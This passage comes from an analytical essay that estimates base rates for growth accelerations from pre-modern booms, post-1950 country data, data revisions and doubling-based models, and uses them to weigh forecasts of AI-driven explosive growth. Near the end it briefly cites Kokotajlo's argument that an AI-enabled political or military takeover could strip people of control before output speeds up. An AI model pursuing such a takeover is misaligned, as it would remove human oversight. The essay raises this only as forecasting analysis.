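At 300 years the chance is 69%. It passes 50% only after about 220 years.

The one-in-ten figure is hard to defend because nobody has a complete list of booms. Goldstone considered them widespread, but a Hoover Institution essay based on the work of Bouscasse and colleagues calls them "occasional". Historians are also likely to miss short booms. If their records omitted every boom that faded in less than 50 years, about 39% of fading booms would be missing, and the true share of booms that lasted would be about one in sixteen rather than one in ten.

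Hindsight makes this worse because growth that lasted is always on the list, while a boom that faded is noticed only if it left impressive buildings, books or records. If historians record only a third of the booms that faded, one success in ten recorded cases means one in 28 actual cases. The table shows how each kind of omission changes the result, with the true average length of fading booms still at 100 years.

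| Years the boom has run | Lasting share really 1 in 10 | Faded booms under 50 years missing | Two-thirds of faded booms missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 150 | 33% | 23% | 14% |
| 300 | 69% | 58% | 43% |
| 500 | 94% | 91% | 85% |

Leaving out short booms also makes the average boom look longer. In the third column, the recorded booms that faded would have lasted 150 years on average. A forecaster who used both recorded figures, one in ten and 150 years, would happen to get the right answer at 150 years, but would get 45% instead of 58% at 300 years.

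The share of booms that lasted and the average length therefore have to come from the same list of booms. Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain had 143 periods of at least three consecutive years of growth between 1348 and 1870. Counting each as a boom would reduce the lasting share to around 1%, but the average length would also fall to a few years. Surviving for a decade or two would then be much stronger evidence that a boom will last than it is in this example.

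The choice of starting date also depends on hindsight. If English growth began in 1600, it had run for 150 years by 1750, and the original assumptions give a 33% chance that it would last. A start in 1650 lowers the chance to 23%, and a start in 1700 lowers it to 15%. Historians still disagree about which date is right. Dutch growth that began in 1500 would have had the same 33% chance in 1650, just before output per person fell.

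If the Greek boom ran from 800 to 300 BCE, the formula gives it a 94% chance of lasting, yet it faded. One such case could be bad luck, but the formula also assumes that all temporary booms face the same risk of fading, which is probably wrong. Suppose half of them last 20 years on average and the other half 180, so that the overall average is still 100. Almost all the temporary booms that reach 300 years then belong to the longer-lived half, and the chance that a boom of that age will last drops from 69% to 54%.

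## Growth accelerations in countries since 1950

There is only one world economy, and most of its history is poorly measured, but economists have annual output figures for more than a hundred countries since 1950. They can therefore count dozens of accelerations and see what followed each one. The main studies measure growth in output per person.

These cases are limited evidence about world growth. Most of the countries were poorer than the leading economies and could speed up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

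### How often countries speed up

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 110 countries for accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. A country had to meet three conditions:

- growth of at least 3.5% a year over eight years
- an increase of at least 2 percentage points over the preceding period of the same length
- output per person at the end of the eight years above its earlier peak, which rules out mere recoveries

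"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) identifies 83 accelerations in 60 countries, 23 of which had two. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average. In South Korea, it went from 0.6% to 6.9% a year around 1962. Across all countries, there were 3,097 years in which an acceleration could have started, so the frequency was 83/3,097, or 2.7% a year. That is roughly a one-in-four chance per decade.

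The frequency of accelerations was 8.4% a year in the 1950s, when Europe was still recovering from the war, and 1.6% in the 1980s. It also depends on cutoffs that Hausmann and colleagues call "admittedly arbitrary". Requiring only five years of fast growth raises the count to 125, and requiring ten lowers it to 37. Moving either growth threshold by half a percentage point has a smaller effect, giving counts between 67 and 93.

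Jones and Olken (2007), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, instead used Bai and Perron's test for trend breaks, which counts a change only if it stands out from a country's usual annual fluctuations. In 125 countries they found 30 breaks to faster growth and 43 to slower growth. The count is low because the test misses most small breaks. In their simulations, it detected 91% of breaks that were twice the standard deviation of annual fluctuations, but only 24% of those that were half the standard deviation. It also found breaks in about 11% of simulated records that had none. At that rate, about 14 of the 125 countries would show a break even if trend growth had never changed in any of them.

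A filter for sudden accelerations can also miss gradual ones. The Hausmann filter finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite India's impressive growth, according to *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* from SUERF, a European network of central bankers and academics. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, divide the same history into longer periods and find two accelerations, with growth rising from 2.1% to 4.2% in 1993 and to 6.3% in 2002. The filter could therefore miss a smooth acceleration like the one in Roodman's model if growth rose slowly enough.

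### Why nobody saw them coming

Hausmann and colleagues tested whether better export prices, political upheaval or economic reform predicted accelerations. For the accelerations that happened, their model gave an average probability of 10.1%. A forecaster who knew only the overall frequency would have given 6.6%. Both figures are higher than 2.7% because the model allowed the starting date to be a year early or late.

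About half of the accelerations came during or soon after a change of political regime, but only 13.6% of regime changes led to an acceleration. Economic reform preceded or accompanied only 14.5% of accelerations. Pritchett (2016) notes in *Institutions, Growth Accelerations and Growth Collapses* that slow-changing institutions can't easily explain a sudden turning point. A forecaster can use these data to estimate roughly how many countries will have an acceleration in a decade, but can learn very little from them about which countries those will be.

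### How long fast growth lasts

For 69 of the 83 accelerations, Hausmann and colleagues had enough data to follow the country for about another decade. Growth stayed at 2% a year or more in 37 cases, was positive but slower in 16, and was negative in the other 16. They call the 37 "sustained", but 2% is about the long-run average for rich countries, so a country could lose most of the extra growth from its acceleration and still be counted as sustaining it.

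Japan's growth, for example, rose from 5.8% to 9.0% around 1958, and the acceleration counts as sustained. But by Pritchett and Summers's dating, growth fell to 3.4% after 1970, well below its rate before the acceleration. Of the 37 sustained accelerations, 12 began in countries that were already growing by 2% or more. Only 25 of the 69 accelerations clearly took a country from below 2% growth to at least 2%.

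Pritchett and Summers asked more generally whether countries that grow fast in one decade also grow fast later. A correlation of 1 between growth in the two periods would mean that differences in growth persisted perfectly, and 0 would mean that past growth did not help predict future growth.

| Decades compared | Correlation of countries' growth rates |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
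| Two decades in between | −0.02 to 0.15 |

This is regression to the mean. An unusually fast decade tends to combine lasting advantages with luck, and the luck usually doesn't repeat. Their estimates imply a simple forecasting rule, with a coefficient of roughly 0.3:

expected growth = average growth + 0.3 × (current growth − average growth)

If the average is 2% a year, the forecast for a country growing at 8% is about 3.8% a year over the next decade. Fast growth persists more than slow growth, however. When estimated separately, the coefficient is 0.44 for countries above the average and 0.07 for those below it, which raises the forecast to 4.6%.

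Measurement error makes growth look less persistent than it is, because an error in the output figure for 1980 distorts growth in the 1970s and the 1980s in opposite directions. Suppose the true correlation between growth in neighbouring decades is 0.5 and growth rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across countries. Independent errors of 5% in the level of output at the start and end of each decade would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.39. Pritchett and Summers fit trends through all the years of a decade, which weakens this effect. An error at a shared boundary also can't explain why the correlation is even lower for decades further apart, so most of the regression to the mean is probably real.

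Regression to the mean is strongest after the fastest growth. Pritchett and Summers list 28 spells of growth above 6% a year, with a median length of nine years. That median partly reflects their method, which allows no spell shorter than eight years and includes seven that were still running when the data ended. Of the 21 completed spells, only two were followed by even faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Median growth after the completed spells was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. China was the main exception, with growth above 6% for 33 years by 2010.

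### Why the leading economies are different

The United States, which has led the world economy throughout this period, has grown much more steadily. Jones and Olken found that its growth averaged 3.3% a year in its best ten years and 1.0% in its worst. Nearly every other country had a decade well above that range and another well below it. The Hausmann filter identifies an American acceleration in 1961, from 0.9% to 3.9%, but Pritchett and Summers report no lasting break in American growth, so this was probably a period of fast growth within a stable trend.

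Denmark's growth was steady for even longer. Extending its 1890 to 1916 growth rate predicts its income per person in 2010 to within 1.3%. But Denmark was growing at close to the world average, so a forecaster who assumed regression to the mean would have got much the same answer. Calling the leaders steady also involves some hindsight, since a country that stops growing drops out of the group. Argentina, for example, was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890.

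Accelerations were less common in richer countries, at 2.0% a year in the richest quarter of the sample and 3.4% in the poorest. When growth sped up in Jones and Olken's data, trade rose by about a quarter as a share of output, while faster accumulation of machines and buildings explained only 7% of the extra growth. This is another reason not to apply the country rate to the world. A country can sell more to richer countries and copy their methods, but the world as a whole has no richer economy to sell to or copy, although its countries can trade more with each other.

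Growth can also accelerate in many countries without accelerating worldwide. Between two and three accelerations began in an average year of the Hausmann sample, yet growth in total world output has slowed since the 1960s. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China and India kept up their 2000–2010 growth rates until 2033, while total output in the rest of the world grew by 2% a year, world output would grow by 4.45% a year in the second decade, far below 30%.

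Japan's output per person grew by 9% a year from 1959 to 1970. This supports the case for faster growth because it shows that the ordinary difficulties of building factories and retraining workers don't limit an economy to the 2% a year typical of rich countries. But Japan could adopt existing technology, so we can't infer from its growth how fast the leading economies could grow by developing new technology.

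### What happens when the data change

Most of these studies use the Penn World Table, a database that converts each country's output into common international prices. In *Is Newer Better?*, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009) compared versions 6.1 and 6.2, which came out four years apart and used the same price survey and almost the same methods. Across countries, the difference between the two versions in average growth from 1970 to 1999 had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 1.5% a year. For growth in single years, it was 5.4 points. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in version 6.1 and the second fastest in version 6.2.

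The revisions were largest in small countries and those with poor statistics. They were also larger for years further from 1996, the year of the price survey, because the table's compilers estimate each earlier year from the one after it, so errors accumulate.

Johnson and colleagues then ran the Hausmann filter on both versions. It found 82 accelerations in the older one, leaving out a Botswanan case that the newer data didn't cover, and 83 in the newer one. Only 65 appeared in both. Seventeen, including India's in 1982, appeared only in the older version, and 18 appeared only in the newer one. The yearly frequency therefore hardly changed, but a researcher looking for the causes of accelerations would have studied a noticeably different set of countries.

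Hausmann and colleagues had made a similar check against the World Bank's figures. Of the 56 accelerations that they could compare, 46 appeared in both sources, though often with different starting dates. In some of the others, growth in the World Bank's figures didn't speed up at all:

| Acceleration | Penn World Table, growth before and after | World Bank, growth before and after |
|---|---|---|
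| Haiti, 1990 | −2.3%, 12.7% | −1.4%, −5.0% |
| Chad, 1973 | −0.7%, 7.3% | −1.6%, −3.5% |
| Syria, 1974 | 2.6%, 4.8% | 5.0%, 4.2% |
| Sri Lanka, 1979 | 1.9%, 4.1% | 3.3%, 3.3% |

A moderate error in one year's output figure can create a false acceleration. The filter fits one trend to the years up to the starting date and another to the years after it, and both trends include the starting year. If the output figure for that year alone is about 11% too low, the error lowers measured growth before the date by 1 percentage point and raises measured growth after it by 1 point. Together these meet the filter's 2-point condition, even if the country's growth never changed.

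World estimates for the distant past have much larger errors, though spread over longer periods. A typical modern acceleration of 4.7 points is about four times the 1.1-point spread between the two versions of the Penn World Table. That ratio is somewhat too high, because the spread would be wider over eight years than over 29. By contrast, the acceleration around the year 1 in Kremer's population figures is about as large as its standard error. If a routine revision can remove a fifth of the modern accelerations, a forecaster should expect better data to remove a larger share of the smaller accelerations proposed for the centuries before 1700.

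Comparing versions also understates the true error, because mistakes in the shared price survey or in a country's own statistics can remain after a revision. Comparing the early population series understates their error too, because their compilers copied one another.

With more than eighty modern cases, the accelerations that disappeared and those that appeared nearly cancelled out. World history has too few cases for errors to cancel out this way. If one of the three accelerations on a forecaster's list turns out to be an error, the estimated frequency falls by a third.

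## Turning past accelerations into a probability

In a 2018 blog post about how quickly advanced AI might transform the world, Christiano proposed a test that needs only output figures. He calls the change a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles within some four-year period, which takes growth of 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. He expects the same order at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

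The test measures how abruptly growth rises, not how likely it is to rise. It is still useful for studying the past because it gives a fixed rule for identifying abrupt accelerations.

### The doubling test applied to history

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, with no record of an earlier doubling within a 24,000-year period. It doubled again in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, having never before doubled within a 4,000-year period.

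A third case came close to breaking the rule. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The later doubling doesn't break the rule because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts thinks this may be a different kind of case, because output fell between 1100 and 1300.

The figures come from a Wikipedia table based mostly on De Long's estimates. AI Impacts is less sure of the earliest case because there are few figures for the years before 10,000 BCE. Near the end of that period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. According to a May 2020 note still on the page, the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong.

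The later of the two cases could easily be a data error. Kremer's series has 7 million people in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000 BCE and 27 million in 2000 BCE. The true figure for 4000 BCE could be 9 million, since an error of 29% is small for a date that long ago. In that case, if growth was steady between the dates, population would have doubled in about 5,100 years before 4000 BCE and in about 1,400 years after it. The second doubling would have taken slightly more than a quarter as long as the first, so population would pass the test.

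The near-case after 1300 depends on how De Long estimated income. In his figures, output in 1300 was only 1.7 times its level in the year 1. In Roodman's, it was 2.5 times that level, so the long stretch without a doubling disappears.

The Industrial Revolution is not one of these two cases. In Christiano's list of doublings, none took less than a third as long as the one before, so industrial growth passes the test easily. But Roodman includes it when he writes that growth has accelerated markedly "at least twice" in 10,000 years, meaning the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Each list has two entries, and they share only the start of farming. A forecaster who wants to know how often growth rises greatly, whether suddenly or not, needs Roodman's list.

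### Two base rates from the same two events

Suppose large accelerations happen at random, at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one more is then:

chance = 1 − e^(−events so far × length of forecast ÷ length of record)

The calculations below are illustrations, because two events can't establish that the rate is constant.

The record contains two accelerations in about 120 centuries, which implies a 1.7% chance of another in the next century. Output doubled about 15.5 times over that period, and it would double four more times in the coming century if growth stays a little below 3%. Measuring time in doublings instead of years therefore raises the chance to 40%, 24 times as high.

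The estimate also depends on which events are counted. If one of the two is an artefact of bad data, the chance per century falls to 0.8% counting by years and 23% counting by doublings. There is also a reason to drop the start of farming even if the data are accurate. The record begins in 10,000 BCE largely because farming began soon afterwards, so including that event overestimates how often accelerations happen. Leaving it out also gives 23%.

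With so few events, the rate itself is very uncertain. One standard way to allow for this is the Jeffreys prior, which in this calculation works like half an extra event:

chance of no acceleration = (record ÷ (record + forecast))^(events + 0.5)

The table shows the results for the next century. The last column gives the range that contains the true chance with 95% probability, if the rate is constant and the prior is reasonable.

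| Events counted | Unit | Simple estimate | With the prior | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | years | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% to 5% |
| 1 | years | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% to 4% |
| 2 | doublings | 40% | 44% | 10% to 81% |
| 1 | doublings | 23% | 29% | 3% to 70% |

A more sceptical prior changes the estimate greatly. Suppose a forecaster starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one acceleration in 50 doublings. Adding two accelerations in 15.5 doublings gives a 16% chance of an acceleration in the next century, and adding only one gives 11%. The historical record is too short to outweigh either prior.

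In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel makes a similar estimate without a deadline. If growth has jumped twice, he thinks the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%, depending on the prior. The chance for this century could still be much lower. At two events per 15.5 doublings, the chance passes 50% after 5.4 doublings, or about 125 years at 3% growth. If the rate is measured per year instead of per doubling, it takes about 4,200 years.

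### Years or doublings

Christiano counts by doublings because he thinks the wait for an acceleration depends on the current growth rate. He would test this by picking a moment in history, looking a few doublings ahead and checking whether the rate had risen. He also treats three periods as roughly equally informative: everything before 10,000 BCE, the years from then to 1500, and the five centuries since.

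Another commenter in the same discussion traces much of the disagreement between Christiano and Garfinkel to this choice. A thousand years without acceleration is weak evidence against Christiano's view if it comes early in the record, when output might not double even once in a thousand years. At modern growth rates, a thousand years would include more than forty doublings. Garfinkel's regressions instead give every year the same weight.

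Counting by years has a serious problem because the answer depends on where the record starts. The next table keeps the same two events but moves the start back, using Deevey's population figures instead of output for the years before 10,000 BCE.

| Record starts in | Doublings since then | Chance per century, by years | Chance per century, by doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 15.5 | 1.7% | 40% |
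| 300,000 BCE | 17.5 | 0.07% | 37% |
| 1 million BCE | 20.5 | 0.02% | 32% |

The timing of the two accelerations also favours a constant chance per doubling over a constant chance per year. If accelerations were equally likely in every year since 300,000 BCE, the chance that two of them would both fall in the last 12,000 years would be about 1 in 600. If they were equally likely in every doubling, it would be 78%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an earlier acceleration that later faded would not show up in Deevey's few figures. Still, it makes a constant chance per year hard to believe for accelerations that last.

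Accelerations probably come from what people do, such as inventing, trading and copying one another, and people do far more of it per year than they used to. World output in 2019 was about 46,000 times its level in 10,000 BCE, so treating a year then as equal to a year now makes little sense. This supports using a clock that runs faster as the economy grows, but it doesn't establish that the clock should advance exactly once per doubling.

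The best-known objection to counting by doublings is that output has doubled more than four times since 1913 without any lasting acceleration after the first half-century. The total of 15.5 doublings already includes these, so lowering the estimate for them again would count them twice. At the assumed rate, there is a 54% chance that 4.7 doublings would pass without an event. Even a forecaster who discarded everything before 1913, and so had no events, would get 27% for the next four doublings from the Jeffreys prior. Most of that 27% comes from the prior, because such a short record contains little information.

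The objection is stronger if slow periods tend to follow slow periods. Christiano accepts that they do, and says decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more stagnation. In that case, the chance of an acceleration in the coming century is lower than the average over the whole record, though nobody in the discussion calculates by how much.

Slower population growth lowers the estimate because fewer new workers means less new output, and so fewer doublings. Roodman's conventional forecast has growth settling at 2.5% a year or less, partly because the United Nations expects population growth to fall from 1% to 0.7% by 2100 even in its high projection. Growth of 2.5% gives 3.6 doublings in a century and a 37% chance of acceleration, while growth of 1.5% gives 2.2 doublings and a 24% chance. The calculation leaves out a further effect. If accelerations come from a growing number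 of people having ideas, slower population growth should also make accelerations rarer per doubling.

Physical limits matter less over one century than in the long run. Four more doublings would make the economy sixteen times its present size, which would break no obvious law of nature. But doublings can't continue forever, so neither can a constant rate per doubling. Limits would also cut a fast acceleration short. In a passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson considers a new growth mode in which output doubles every two years. Twenty such doublings, more than any earlier mode has had, would take forty years, and he doubts there would be room for many faster modes after that.

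### Only a world that grew can ask

Survivorship may bias the count of past accelerations upwards. If growth had never accelerated, there would be few people to study economic history and no statistics for them to use. Any world with growth forecasters has probably already had some accelerations, even if they are rare.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose accelerations happen at a rate of either 0.3 or 0.03 per doubling, and a forecaster considers the two rates equally likely. Seeing exactly two accelerations in 15.5 doublings slightly favours the higher rate, and the chance of another in the next four doublings is then 47%.

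Now suppose nobody could ask the question until at least two accelerations had happened. Our world has had exactly two. Most worlds with forecasters would also have had exactly two if accelerations were rare, but more than two if they were common. The evidence now favours the lower rate by almost eight to one, and the chance falls to 18%.

The true effect is probably smaller, because a world with farming but no industry could still have had scholars who wondered about growth. Philosophers also disagree about how to reason in such cases, and some would give extra weight to theories under which more observers exist. In this example, that weight exactly cancels the correction and brings the answer back to 47%.

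On balance, measuring time in doublings is better than measuring it in years, but the 40% estimate it gives is too high. That estimate includes the event that opened the record, assumes growth won't slow, and doesn't account for survivorship or the tendency of slow periods to persist. Correcting any of these problems would lower it. Measuring in years avoids only the need to forecast future growth, and the result depends almost entirely on the starting date.

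### An acceleration fast enough to matter

These base rates are for the start of a large acceleration. They don't give the chance of 30% growth by a particular date, because an acceleration can take a long time. The Industrial Revolution took centuries, and in Roodman's data, output doubled about four times while growth rose from 0.3% to 3% a year.

Suppose the next acceleration also raises growth tenfold over four doublings, from 3% to 30%. Those doublings would get shorter as growth rose, taking roughly 17, 10, 6 and 3 years, or about 36 years in total. Growth would then reach 30% by 2100 only if the acceleration began by about 2064. Starting from 2026, this gives:

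| Events counted | A large acceleration begins by 2100 | Growth reaches 30% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 19% |
| 1 | 19% | 10% |

The second column assumes that every acceleration is large enough to raise growth to 30% a year. If only half were, its figures would halve. An acceleration as large as the one that came with the start of farming or industry would take growth well past 30%. Output grew about thirty times faster between 1913 and 2019 than between the years 1 and 1700, and a thirtyfold increase from today's rate would mean growth of around 90% a year.

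A list of only the two largest accelerations in 12,000 years can't show how often smaller ones, such as a lasting rise in growth from 3% to 6%, occur. The early data are too noisy to identify the smaller ones.

Christiano sums up his modest conclusion from the record as "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this a significant change from assuming that the future will be like the recent past. Because history neither rules out an acceleration nor shows when one would happen, he looks mainly at what is happening in technology.

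### Whether output is the right yardstick

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author of the AI Impacts check, has argued against using world output to judge the speed of an AI takeoff. He cares about when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, and he thinks that could happen years before output growth speeds up, because a political or military takeover might take less time than building factories and replacing established firms.

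Kokotajlo's example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old path. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual in the conquering countries. In Maddison's figures, Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, but he kept his main objection.

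*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another problem with the doubling test. AI could improve gradually for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then become large enough to double output in a year without an earlier four-year doubling.

Whether total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year depends on how fast AI output grows, according to a reply in the comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose AI can replace people completely and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to match what people produce, so total output had already doubled, even before counting ordinary growth.

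If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by about 27% in the four years before, including ordinary growth of 3% a year, so the economy would fail the test even though the technology had improved at a steady rate throughout.

A transformation can also barely show up in output figures. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price. The same income then buys about 1.8 times as much of the old mix of goods. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper instead, the same income would still buy only about twice as much as it did originally, so measured output would differ little between the two cases.

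These objections weaken a historical base rate less than they weaken a forecast of AI, because output is one of the few things we can compare, even roughly, across 12,000 years. A forecaster interested in political power or the loss of human control would have to collect different events, and the growth record would be only indirect evidence about them.

### Combining the record with other evidence

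Roodman presents his curve as an "outside view", a forecast from the general pattern of past cases. An inside view starts from the details of the present case, such as falling birth rates. He cites findings by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that adding outside views to inside ones improves accuracy. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, he describes the result as black-swan thinking. Giving his curve even a small weight alongside a conventional forecast of slow growth greatly raises the chance of an extreme outcome. A forecaster who gave the curve a 5% weight and the conventional forecast 95% would put the chance of explosive growth at close to 5%.

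Davidson wanted an outside view that gave more weight to recent slow growth. His "growth multiplier" model divides history into periods in which output grows by a factor of 1.6, then calculates the ratio of each period's growth rate to the previous one's. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5. To simulate the future, the model starts from the current growth rate and repeatedly multiplies it by randomly chosen past multipliers, with older ones less likely to be chosen.

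On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% with each doubling of output. If this pattern continues from a growth rate of 3.5%, the next three doublings take about 20, 14 and 10 years, and growth reaches 30% after roughly 60 years. Davidson's full model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, with a 15% chance that it never happens. Roodman's curve gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Much of the difference arises because growth returns quickly to the curve in Roodman's model, while current growth is the new baseline in Davidson's.

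Davidson tested how much the result depends on discounting old data. In his preferred version, an observation from 1820 has 53% of the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE has 23%. Steeper discounts delay explosive growth, but the length of the delay depends on an arbitrary choice of how much output grows in each period. If an observation loses 30% of its weight for each halving of output going back in time, the median date is delayed by 190 years when output grows 1.6-fold per period, but by only 34 years when it doubles. Davidson considers discounts that steep unreasonable, since the estimate then relies almost entirely on data from the last fifty years.

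Davidson acknowledges that he could have measured changes in growth by subtraction instead of division, and that division makes the model predict explosive growth much sooner. Data errors also create false multipliers. In the historical record, a wrong figure creates a false rise and a false fall that offset each other, but a model that draws multipliers at random can draw several false rises or several false falls in a row. This raises both the chance of a very early explosion and the chance of none.

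Davidson doesn't rely on this model for his overall estimate, which is about 30%. By that he means that output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. He builds it from separate judgements:

- a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do any job a skilled person could do remotely
- an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
- a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck stops it

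Multiplying these gives 27%, and explosive growth without such AI adds about one percentage point. Long-run history affects the estimate mainly through the 80% figure. Davidson gives 80% weight to theories in which growth comes from new ideas, partly because they explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. He then makes two adjustments to this figure, which cancel out.

Davidson puts a 2% chance on explosive growth if AI of this kind doesn't arrive, though he thinks 5% to 10% would also be reasonable. His 2% estimate is far below the base rates from counting doublings because he thinks the loop between people and ideas can't restart without something that does the work of more people. A forecaster who finds this explanation unconvincing has less reason to go so low. Davidson calls that position the "ignorance story" and gives it some weight. He points out that an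 economist in 1600 could hardly have imagined what would raise growth, and would have been wrong to rule out faster growth for that reason.

He warns that on another day his 30% might have been 15% or 60%. The estimate for AI is also the oldest part of the calculation, drawing on surveys and reports from 2017 to 2021. If a forecaster today raised it from 45% to 90% and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 54% without any new evidence about past growth.

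Conventional economic forecasts have usually ignored the long record. The projections to 2100 that Davidson reviewed used data from after 1900, and often only from after 1950. Many assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, which rules out explosive growth whatever the data show. In two statistical models, growth averages about 2% a year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so 30% growth would be more than 25 standard deviations away. The implied probability is tiny because the models assume that growth always returns to a fixed average. The economists in the 2018 survey mentioned earlier expected output per person to grow about 2.1% a year.

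| Forecast | Chance of explosive growth | Weight on growth before 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's curve | 50% by 2043 | very high |
| Growth multiplier model | 50% by 2093 | high, but less for older data |
| Davidson's overall view | about 30% by 2100 | moderate, through theories of growth |
| Economists surveyed in 2018 | probably far below 1% by 2100 | apparently little or none |

The historical base rate gives even less support to some recent scenarios. In the 2026 paper on the economic alignment problem, for example, world growth reaches 30% from 2028. At 3% growth, the world economy completes less than a tenth of a doubling in two years. At the historical rate of two events in 15.5 doublings, the chance that any large acceleration begins in that time is only about 1%, so a forecast of explosive growth by 2028 must rest almost entirely on evidence about AI.
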